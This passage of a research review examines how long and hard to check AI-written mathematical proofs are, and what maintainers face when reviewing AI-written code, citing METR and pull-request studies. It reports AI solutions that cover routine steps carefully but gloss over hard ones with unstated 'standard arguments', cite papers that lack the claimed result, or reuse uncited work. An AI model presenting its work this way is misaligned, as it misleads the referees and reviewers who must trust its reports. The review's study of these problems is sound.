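| PutnamBench, from a university competition | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% on average |
| Seed-Prover's 2025 olympiad proofs | 4 | 22,665 | 11,737 | 44% to 54% |

The averages in the last column weight all proofs equally, whatever their length, and long proofs were harder to shorten. Total text fell by 78% on miniF2F and 45% on PutnamBench. The 4,357-line olympiad proof lost 44% of its tokens. If its characters shrank in proportion, it would still be about nine times as long as the informal proof.

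Two-thirds of the shortened PutnamBench proofs ran more than 10% faster in Lean. A few proofs in the study became much slower, usually because the model had replaced a quick argument with a short command that tries every case. Lean had already accepted the longer proofs, so shortening them doesn't make any theorem more certain, and it doesn't fix a badly written statement. Shortening helps an auditor only if the remaining text is easier to understand, and Gu and colleagues didn't test that with human readers.

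### How nine mathematicians rewrote a proof

Kallel and El Louadi open their paper on machine-checked proofs with an example of successful rewriting. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a digested version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Kallel and El Louadi write that five mathematicians published this version within a day, but it has nine authors, who had started before the announcement.

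Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), meaning the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. The OpenAI model found ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε > 0.

The construction treats points as complex numbers, so two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. Prime numbers that factor in a larger number system supply such differences. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. In more complicated number systems, a prime can factor into many pairs, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each pair because either factor can be chosen.

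Suppose the construction uses t primes, each of which breaks into f pairs, and allows powers up to k. It then yields at least

(k + 1)^(tf) / h

differences of absolute value 1, where h is at most r^(2f) and r is a constant for the chosen family of number systems. To prove the theorem, this count has to grow fast enough as f increases.

The OpenAI model set k = 1 and used many primes, so it had to find number systems in which all those primes factor in the right way while r stays small compared with 2^t. After reading the proof, Will Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough. With t = 1, the count is at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f, and k can be as large as needed because r doesn't depend on it. The digest also uses a family of number systems with slightly simpler notation. Its explicit example gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

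This rewriting changed the argument, but as the fraction example suggests, the change was harmless because the mathematicians checked the new proof in its own right and explained where it departs from the AI version. They also connected it to earlier work. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, writes that the AI paper had not properly cited closely related ideas in the literature.

The finished argument is a few pages long and assumes some knowledge of algebraic number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the short length made checking relatively smooth, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer version. The original was already fairly readable, because people at OpenAI had used Codex, the company's coding agent, to improve its presentation. Arul Shankar calls it a very "human" proof.

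Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty roughly by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it, and he guesses that the list for this proof is fairly short. He is interested in how hard proofs are to find, but a proof with a short list should also be easier to digest, since experts can fill in the rest.

Even so, the work took more than a day. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the announcement came with experts' comments, so some experts had studied the proof beforehand. Daniel Litt recalls that OpenAI asked him to check it. He was soon convinced, but spent a fair amount of the following weekend exploring variants. Wood thinks the same group could have found a counterexample themselves in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the AI proof, if they'd had a reason to look for one.

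Formal versions of the disproof are far longer than the digest. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one with 14,831 lines of Lean and reports that another system, Aleph Prover, used roughly 33,000. Both versions assume the same two earlier theorems.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Experts had harder text to work through in October 2026, when an OpenAI release included two manuscripts on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above some fixed number less than 1. It follows from the full Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had yet proved. One manuscript gives the bound 7/8, and the other gives the weaker bound 11/12.

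The proof relies partly on techniques that Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed for another problem. They and other number theorists worked through the proof to find out why it works. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had expected that it would. Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

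Quanta described the proof as unpacked on 19 October, 13 days after its release. Four days later, a more cautious Georgia Tech article, *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Dunn believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, but that he and other mathematicians were still reviewing the proof and its sources. These readers had invented some of the tools used in the proof, and they still had not finished after two and a half weeks.

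In November another mathematician tried a different route, aiming for a shorter and more readable proof. According to *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), the author supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the initial proof and the author then improved it. The resulting bound of 599/600 is enough for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which needs only some number below 1, but it is much weaker than 7/8.

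Some readers need the stronger bound. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) uses 7/8 to limit a constant that is zero if the Riemann hypothesis is true and positive otherwise. The calculation starts from 9/16, which comes from 7/8. The same formula would give 25/36 for the 11/12 manuscript and about 0.99 for 599/600, but the paper has no certified calculation for these weaker bounds. It states the 7/8 bound as an explicit assumption because its author had not examined OpenAI's proof or the Lean version. Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November, implies that the constant is zero, so nobody needs this calculation any more. But the case shows that someone may still have to rely on an obscure proof when the clearer one proves a weaker theorem.

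### Who pays for the rewriting

Universities and research funders seem to have paid for most of the outside work on the unit distance proof. Alon and colleagues acknowledge national research councils, fellowships and private foundations, and list no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI staff had also worked on the text. Dunn and Radziwiłł are professors, so their universities presumably paid for much of their time on the quasi-Riemann proof.

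Companies can also use their own mathematicians. Anthropic describes how two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined an earlier paper by Claude about the zeros of the zeta function and worked out how it related to previous research, while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

None of these arrangements would easily cover a release of 722 manuscripts. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) describes most of them as "unreadable" and says a journal would reject them without review. By mid-October OpenAI had corrected 12 and withdrawn another three.

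On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic are backing the effort, which will pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research. OpenAI is contributing $5 million, which Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents as a response to mathematicians' anger.

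If all $15 million went to the 719 remaining manuscripts, each would get about $21,000. The real amount will be smaller, because the total includes resources as well as cash and the effort also covers work outside OpenAI's release. For comparison, Kallel and El Louadi report that OpenAI put the computing cost of its ten August results at under $2,000 per problem.

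## Whether the length of machine proofs is necessary

Paying experts to rewrite a long proof is worthwhile only if they can make it shorter or clearer. If the extra length comes from repetition and detours, either checkability training or later rewriting could remove it. But if a theorem has no short proof, training can't get a model to write one, and a reward for brevity would do harm because the model could earn it only by leaving out necessary steps. For such a theorem, people would have to rely on a machine check, perhaps with an explanation of the overall plan, as they do for the four colour theorem.

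A proof's length can also be necessary for one method but avoidable with another. For example, proving that n² + n is even by checking each possible last digit of n takes ten cases, which are unnecessary if we factor it as n(n + 1) and note that one of two consecutive integers is always even.

### Theorems with only long proofs

Some theorems have only very long proofs in a given formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules. For any limit on proof length that a computer can calculate from the length of a statement, some theorem needs a longer proof. Otherwise, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every text up to the limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement.

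In the same year, Kurt Gödel stated that a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. A sentence about its own proofs shows how. Let G be the statement "G has no proof in system S with fewer than a billion symbols". If S had such a proof, G would be false, and S could prove that G is false by checking the short proof, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, G is true but has no short proof in S. It does have a very long one, which checks every text of fewer than a billion symbols and confirms that none proves G. A stronger system that can prove S consistent can prove G with just a formal version of the short argument above.

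Lemmas can shorten proofs just as dramatically within one system. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that any proof in pure logic can be rewritten without lemmas. Aryal recalls that Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov showed the rewritten proof can outgrow any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power n, where n is the length of the original. In 1984 the philosopher George Boolos gave an example whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them. A machine or person that misses the right lemma could therefore write an extremely long proof of a theorem that has a short one.

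None of this shows that any particular proof had to be long. To show that the Riemann hypothesis needs a million lines of Lean, we would have to rule out every shorter proof. Logicians have done this for some natural statements in weak systems. The pigeonhole principle states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of steps needed to prove this by resolution, a simple rule used in automatic solvers, grows exponentially with n. But Stephen Cook had already found short proofs of it in a slightly stronger system. Lean's logic is far stronger than either, and no comparable result is known for an ordinary theorem in a system that strong.

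There is also no practical general way to find the shortest proof. A computer could in principle check every text shorter than a known proof, but with 100 possible symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰ texts of only 100 symbols each. A long proof sets an upper limit on the length the theorem needs, and people can lower that limit only by finding a shorter proof. When a proof-shortening program stops making progress, the remaining text may still be longer than necessary.

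### Measuring unnecessary length

Aryal looked for waste in 96 projects chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, and compared them mainly with Mathlib. Because reviewers polish Mathlib's proofs before accepting them, Aryal also measured Lean code from two human research projects, one on Carleson's theorem and one on turning a sphere inside out.

The measurements depend on the idea of compression. Suppose a proof needs the same ten-step argument in three places. Writing it out each time takes 30 steps. The author can instead prove it once as an intermediate claim and refer to it three times. If setting up the claim takes one step and each reference takes one, the total is 14. But if the proof needs the argument only once, making it a separate claim lengthens the proof from ten steps to 12.

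To measure how much of the possible compression an author achieves, Aryal expands each proof by removing all its intermediate claims, then searches the result for repeated pieces. Aryal counts compression in halvings. For example, an expanded proof might have 64 steps. If the author's useful claims reduce it to 32, and naming every worthwhile repetition would reduce it to 16, the author has achieved one of two possible halvings, or 50%.

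| Collection | Proofs larger with their intermediate claims than without | Available compression achieved | The same, for proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| AI proofs on sphere packing | 50% | 14% | 33% |
| AI proofs from the 2025 Putnam competition | 67% | 30% | not given |
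| AI proofs from the 2025 olympiad | 55% | 33% | not given |

The AI systems waste space by stating claims that do not shorten the proof and by repeating arguments that they could have stated once. Longer proofs might be harder to organise, so Aryal also compared proofs of similar expanded size. Mathlib's proofs still achieved more of the available compression at every size from 30 steps up. The olympiad row is the least reliable, because 67% of the theorems no longer compiled with the version of Lean used in the study, and only 29 proofs were left to measure.

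The waste is smaller than these percentages suggest. Aryal's averages imply that needless claims add about 5% to the size of a typical OpenAI proof and 1% to a Mathlib one. Removing them and naming every worthwhile repetition would shorten the typical OpenAI proof by about 10%, too little to make an unreadable proof readable. A few proofs, including some in Mathlib, could shrink much more. One Mathlib proof, which calculates that the determinant of a particular 8-by-8 table of numbers is 1, expands to 561,653 steps but could fit in 21,052. Its author's intermediate claims don't shorten it.

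Part of the gap between 40% and 13% arises because 47% of OpenAI's proofs contain intermediate claims, compared with 17% of Mathlib's. Among the proofs that contain them, roughly 85% of OpenAI's and 76% of Mathlib's would be smaller without them. Human authors evidently write claims for reasons other than saving space. A claim used only once can still help the reader see what the next few lines are meant to prove, and deleting it might make the proof harder to audit.

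### How much of the length is automation

Most of the extra length in OpenAI's proofs comes from automation. A Lean author can call a tool such as omega, which solves simple problems about whole numbers. The author types one word, and the tool writes a detailed justification into the expression that the kernel checks. OpenAI's proofs call such tools 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Mathlib's. The justifications make up 32% of the steps in OpenAI's proofs and 9% in Mathlib's.

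Someone reading the Lean source sees only the word "omega", so this part of the length adds very little for a human to read, though it gives the kernel more to check.

Automation doesn't fully explain the difference in length. If one picks a project at random from each library, OpenAI's has longer proofs 87% of the time. This fell to 73% when Aryal left out proofs that call automation, where an even split would be 50%. But OpenAI's proofs are about as long as those in the human research projects, with medians of 27 and 29 steps per theorem, compared with 18.5 for Mathlib. Some of the difference from Mathlib may therefore come from comparing a polished library with work aimed at one result.

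Without automation, OpenAI's proofs would also compress about as much as Mathlib's if both made good use of the claims already written. But that measure misses repeated arguments that nobody turned into a claim. When Aryal counted every repeated piece, the OpenAI proofs without automation still had 1.5 times as much available compression as Mathlib's.

Even the broader measure finds only exact repetition. Suppose a proof shows separately that 3 × 4, 7 × 8 and 11 × 12 are even. A mathematician would replace the three arguments with one lemma that n(n + 1) is always even, but Aryal's method would not count them as repetition. It also can't detect when a different argument would be shorter. The 10% saving is therefore closer to a minimum. The ProofOptimizer program, which could change the argument, shortened proofs from a university competition by 57% on average.

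Machine proofs don't have to be long. Aryal notes that more than a third of the proofs found in 2021 by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than Mathlib's proofs of the same results.

### Rebuilding results that Euclid could cite

Euclid's *Elements* is a cleaner test, because every proposition already has a fairly short proof from the same starting points. If an AI proof is longer, the extra length can't be necessary. Li and colleagues found that models cite definitions and other foundations where Euclid cites earlier theorems. They took several precautions to check that this pattern was stable.

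Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole work three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. Li and colleagues then measured the citation overlap between pairs of proofs by dividing the number of shared sources by the total number of distinct sources. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two of four sources, so the overlap is 0.5. The overlap averaged about 0.68 between Opus runs, but only 0.37 between Opus and the human text.

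An AI judge also compared the arguments themselves, and two human experts reviewed all the apparent errors and a sample of the proofs that seemed to take a different route. For Opus, 68.2% of the final proofs followed the human argument at a different level of detail, for instance by naming a postulate that Euclid leaves unstated. Another 4.6% had exactly the same citations, and 27.2% took a different route. So for most propositions, the model only made the human argument more explicit. It took a different route much more often on harder propositions, rising from 10% of those with the shortest human proofs to 69% of those with the longest.

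For the proofs that took a different route, Li and colleagues traced everything the human proof relied on, including the sources behind its sources. On average, 47% of the sources that only the AI cited appeared in this background. In those cases, the model often worked from the material behind a known theorem when it could have cited the theorem itself. The rest of its extra sources came from elsewhere, so rebuilding known theorems is only part of the explanation.

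The model's extra sources were also more likely to depend on one another. At least one such link appeared in 76.9% of the model's sets, compared with 29.5% of the human sets. The model's sets were larger, which makes a link more likely, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison using only sets of three or more sources. The difference shrank but remained, at 83.5% against 57.4%. A reader may have to keep track of these links as well as the individual citations.

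Li and colleagues prompted GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, but this had almost no effect on its citations. Giving it a table of theorem statements from earlier books brought its citations slightly closer to Euclid's, but 42% to 48% of them still went to foundations. Training might work better, for example by rewarding models for citing known results, but Li and colleagues didn't try it.

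Taking a different route also does little to explain the length of these proofs, since a model can evidently choose an unfamiliar argument and still write it concisely. Fable took a different route for only 7% of propositions, yet wrote the longest proofs, averaging 702 words. GPT-6 Astra took a different route for 35% and averaged 375 words, not much above the human average of 314.

### What referees found in shorter proofs

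First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on current research problems whose solutions are unpublished. Its first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, which helped persuade them to add more structure.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems, each with a human solution of at most eight pages, and limited the AI solutions to 12 pages. At least two of 30 expert referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. Seven problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. One of these solutions impressed the referees with its new approach to a problem about random processes.

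The referees often complained that the AI solutions covered routine parts meticulously but glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by "standard arguments" that they didn't give, or by citing papers that didn't contain the result. This matches Tao's description of AI writing. An editor would have to cut the routine parts and also add text at the difficult step, which would help only if the step is true.

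Missing references also slow readers down. Several solutions to a geometry problem closely followed an earlier paper by the problem's author, in places line by line, and reused its terms and labels without citing it. A referee who knew of the connection could have compared the two texts and concentrated on the differences.

Even at this length, experts often disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the referees' reports to test AI checkers. It starts with 39 solutions, removes those from one especially error-prone system, and keeps only those on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 left, 13 were flawed. The other three systems had submitted 29 or 30 solutions, so the referees must have disagreed about nearly half of them. Some of these disagreements may have been minor, such as whether a gap needed small or large revisions.

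A third batch followed in October, with human solutions of up to 12 pages. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the best of five systems, ProofCouncil, passed nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra passed seven, though a solution could pass with small errors. The batch shows that current systems can often prove research results within roughly the length a person would need. Its scores can't be used to measure how much AI systems had improved since the second batch, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

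### A 940-page human draft

The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to have an obvious human counterpart. On the day Alpöge released his 17 million lines of Lean, Ravi Vakil of Stanford published a draft in which Alessandro Masullo tries to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. Torres gives the draft's length as 940 pages. If the machine proof would fill 60,000 pages, as Landymore reports, it is about 64 times as long.

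We can learn little from that ratio about how long a proof needs to be, because nobody has established that Masullo's draft is a proof. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months, that Masullo was still incorporating his feedback, and that it was "so far looking good". They had planned to spend a year polishing the text before announcing it. Within hours of its release, readers using AI models reported problems. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said these would have to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof. As of late November, they had not accepted it.

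A written paper can also cite published theorems, but a Lean proof without extra assumptions has to prove every result it uses that Mathlib lacks. Torres relays the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that Alpöge's argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Some of the 17 million lines may therefore prove results that a paper would cite. Adding those results to Mathlib would shorten the Lean proof without changing its ideas.

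There is better evidence that much of the machine proof was unnecessary. Alpöge himself expected massive simplification, and Anthropic's second Lean proof, five days later, proved the same theorems in far less code. Neither fact shows how short a proof could become. If Masullo's draft is correct, the hypothesis has a written proof of under 1,000 pages, given the published results it cites, but a short proof may exist even if the draft fails.

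Even 940 pages would take 470 hours to read at half an hour per page, or about three months of full-time work. The reader in the simple model, with 100 hours to spend, would have a 17% chance of finding a single flaw. Vakil asked other mathematicians to check the draft quickly, fill any small gaps and formalise it.

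## What reviewers pay when AI writes the code

Programmers usually read each other's code before it goes into use. On GitHub, the largest site for shared code, someone who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which lists the lines to add and remove. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge it. The maintainer looks for defects, but also wants code that the next programmer can understand and change, and someone who can answer for it if it fails. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, add that reviewing spreads knowledge through a team.

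Tests can find only some defects. A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A program that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried. Passing tests are also no evidence that people could repair the code next year.

### Two correct ways to sort a list

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a Python routine that sorts a list of numbers, a. A plain answer moves each number left until it is in place:

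```
for i in range(1, len(a)):
    j = i
    while j > 0 and a[j-1] > a[j]:
        a[j-1], a[j] = a[j], a[j-1]
        j -= 1
```

The AI system could also write a bitonic sorter, a method that suits hardware able to make many comparisons at once:

```
n, k = len(a), 2
while k <= n:
    j = k // 2
    while j > 0:
        for i in range(n):
            m = i ^ j
            if m > i and (a[i] > a[m]) == ((i & k) == 0):
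                a[i], a[m] = a[m], a[i]
        j //= 2
    k *= 2
```

There is a good reason to want the second routine. To sort 1,024 numbers, the plain loop may need 523,776 comparisons, while the bitonic sorter always needs 28,160. Both are correct and short, but a reviewer has much more to establish for the sorter:

| Question | Plain loop | Bitonic sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Can a number get lost? | No, the code only swaps | No, the code only swaps |
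| Does it stop? | Yes, j falls at every step | Yes, j halves and k doubles |
| Which lengths work? | All | Powers of two, so the reviewer must also read the code that calls it |
| Why is the result in order? | Before each round, the first i numbers are already in order | It depends on a fact about lists that rise and then fall |

The fact in the last row is that one round of swaps can split such a list into a low half and a high half. In the list 2, 5, 8, 9, 7, 6, 3, 1, the round compares each of the first four numbers with the one four places later and puts the smaller first. The list becomes 2, 5, 3, 1, 7, 6, 8, 9, and every number in the first half is now smaller than every number in the second. Each half again rises and then falls when read as a circle, so repeating the step at distance two and then at distance one sorts the list.

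The reviewer must then confirm that the code creates such lists by sorting neighbouring blocks in opposite directions. The expression (i & k) == 0 picks the direction. If someone typed j instead of k there, the routine would still return the right result for 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 3, 4, but it would return 1, 3, 2, 4 unchanged. A test suite with only one sorted and one reversed list of four numbers would miss the mistake, and a tired reader might miss it too.

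A reviewer who knows the zero-one principle can verify the sorter for short lists by testing it. The sorter makes the same comparisons whatever the numbers are, and a routine of this kind sorts every list of a given length if it sorts every list of zeros and ones of that length. Eight numbers therefore require only 256 tests. For 1,024 numbers, the reviewer would need 2¹⁰²⁴ tests, which is too many to run, and so has to follow the argument instead.

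The sorter is also harder to change later. If someone wants to sort orders by price and keep orders with the same price in date order, the plain loop needs only a different comparison. The bitonic sorter may reorder equal items, so a programmer would have to redesign it.

### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with human judgement twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which the agent could not see. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

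Four of those 15 had passed all the tests, but one of them still had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two were hard to read or maintain. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a patch acceptable, about a third of the time it took to write one from scratch.

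One task was to cut a piece out of a text without splitting characters that consist of several codes, as many emoji do. The human version first checks whether the text is empty and, if so, returns an empty result. The agent's version counts the boundaries between characters, adds one, and then checks whether the total is zero, which it never can be. The function still gives the right answer for an empty text, but a reviewer has to trace the rest of the code to confirm this.

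In the second study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects to judge 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding ability. The maintainers also judged 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

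Even on this scale, the models scored on average 24 points lower than they did on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The gap looks larger when METR converts the scores into the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' verdicts, though both figures rely on extrapolation.

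Maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they refused. Some patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus failed only on code quality more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

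These figures probably understate how well the agents would do in normal use. A human contributor can revise a patch after criticism, but the agents had only one attempt. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. All five models are now at least a year old.

OpenAI points out that tests may also reject a different, equally good solution, because programmers often write them to confirm one particular change. METR looked for this in 27 of the problems and found it in one.

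### Wrong code and costly code

A reviewer should reject wrong code, however easy it is to read. When correct code takes too long to check, rejecting it wastes useful work, but merging it unread is risky because the reviewer doesn't know it is correct. Studies of pull requests usually record only whether the maintainers merged them, so they don't distinguish wrong code from correct code that takes too long to check.

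Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, come closest to separating them. They searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-made contributions, and found 1,786 in 76 projects. There were at most five a month until the summer of 2025, and 335 in July 2026. Maintainers often closed them without explanation. Where they gave reasons, sometimes several for one pull request, the commonest were these:

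| What the reason is about | Reasons, with the number of pull requests |
|---|---|
| The code is wrong | It does not fix the problem (64); it does not build (42) |
| The code is costly to check or maintain | No adequate evidence of testing (67); unreasonable size (37); poor code or tests (36) |
| The code could be either | The changes make no sense to the maintainer (122) |
| Nobody needs the code | No value to the project (92); duplicate (76); a fault that never occurs or a feature nobody discussed (46) |
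| The contributor or the rules | Breach of the project's AI policy (141); breach of other guidelines (88); the author's profile (82) |
| Appearance | It looks AI-written (117) |

The 122 changes that made no sense to a maintainer may have been nonsense, or correct but obscure, and the maintainer had no easy way to tell which. A minority of the reasons were faults in the code. Many of these pull requests would have wasted a maintainer's time even if the code had been better.

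*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) also found no clear reason for 151 of the 306 rejected AI-agent fixes it examined. Among the rest, the most common objection was that the fix was not relevant, followed by faults in how the agent had implemented it.

A merge doesn't prove that code is good either. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 73.5% of the changes in which agents reorganised existing code. Many of the merged changes added warnings from Pylint, a program that looks for likely errors and poor style, although they often also removed old ones.

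Simple code can also have serious security flaws. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code by three models with human code. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, and had fewer maintainability problems, but it had more high-risk security flaws. A reviewer who trusted code because it was easy to read could have missed them.

Maintainers face the same difficulty when they check bug reports. A report often includes a reproducer, a small program that makes the bug appear. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that maintainers rejected 24% of openly AI-written reproducers (eight of only 34) and 5% of the others.

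### Size, speed and acceptance

Maintainers accept pull requests from AI agents less often than human ones in most studies, though not all. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests about slow code in five projects. The projects merged 41% of the ag

' requests and 80% of the human ones. People other than the author looked at both kinds about equally often, but they approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the humans'. Projects merged almost all the approved requests of both kinds. The rest of the gap comes from human authors who merged their own work without approval. Nearly all the agent requests came from one product, Devin, and the records don't show what the reviewers disliked.

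*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), another study of performance changes, found a much smaller difference, at 57% against 65%. The median time to merge was 2.65 hours for human changes and 0.03 hours, or under two minutes, for changes by agents. Hardly anyone could review a performance change in two minutes, so in many cases developers were probably accepting their own agent's work with little reading. Human and agent changes had similar effects on the code's complexity, but the agents had more extreme cases.

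Studies have found AI-written pull requests to be both larger and smaller than human ones. Agarwal and colleagues list studies with each result, some of which use different selections from the same data. The evidence that large changes fare worse is stronger. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which maintainers merged larger agent changes less often.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that human pull requests with more review activity are more likely to be merged, while agent pull requests with more review activity are less likely to be. This may be because people use criticism to improve their work, while a long discussion of an agent's work mostly means that something is wrong with it. The study is observational and can't confirm this explanation.

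Whether people are checking less carefully is also in dispute. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' code over seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their own reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of human code in the same projects fell over the period. The researchers suspect that reviewers had grown used to approving, but the study had no measure of the code's quality. Fewer comments and more approvals would be reasonable if the agents had improved.

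Agarwal and colleagues found a seemingly opposite trend. Projects merged over half of agents' changes without any human review in mid-2025, but only about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human changes. Both trends could be real, since more changes can get a review while each review becomes lighter. The researchers also warn that their results depend on definitions. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

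### Finding bugs in code you did not write

Experiments can separate the difficulty of checking from the quality of the code, because the researchers know where the errors are. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one short Java method alone and another with a chatbot's help. One task was to calculate an invoice. Participants only read the description of a third task. The researchers made sure the code worked, then put four errors into each participant's own two methods and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants did not know beforehand that errors would be added.

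| Code | Errors found | Average time | Correct code wrongly marked, as a share of all marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own work and 34% of those they found in the chatbot's. One admitted to stopping as soon as the tests passed and leaving the rest to "my future self".

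On these small tasks, the chatbot still saved time overall, since it cut about ten minutes from the writing and added half a minute to the later check. The balance could be different in a large program, where people return to code after months and a missed error does more harm. A maintainer who receives a stranger's pull request is also closer to the last row of the table than to the second. That row shows how much harder it is to check code that one had no part in writing, but it doesn't compare AI code with human code.

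People may also learn less about work they let AI do. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers used an unfamiliar software library, some with AI help. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that those with help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, with the widest gap on debugging questions. Participants who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who only had it write code.

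The largest experiment, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), found no harm to the people who later extended code written with AI. Of its 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. The first group added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. New participants, assigned at random, then extended those solutions without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of similar quality, whether or not the first group had used AI. This is good evidence that AI help need not make code harder to maintain. But the tools dated from late 2024, before agents wrote whole changes by themselves, and a person had shaped every solution. The lead author works for a company that sells software for measuring code quality.

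### Smaller changes, disclosure and bans

Some projects and developers try to make AI-written changes smaller. Seven of the developers Oertel and colleagues interviewed now ask for less code at a time. Smaller changes fare better in the repository studies, but they also tend to involve easier tasks, so nobody knows how much a size limit would achieve by itself. Splitting a change doesn't reduce the amount of code to read, and a reviewer may miss a fault that spans two parts.

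A size limit would also do little against slop. The median pull request in the collection by Raskin and colleagues changed only 37 lines, and 95% changed fewer than about 1,600. Maintainers spend their time working out whether a change is worth having, and that can be just as hard when the change is short.

Under disclosure rules, contributors are expected to say when they have used AI. They volunteered this in only 14% of the slop pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. These are the cases that annoyed maintainers, so the disclosure rate among all AI-assisted work may be higher.

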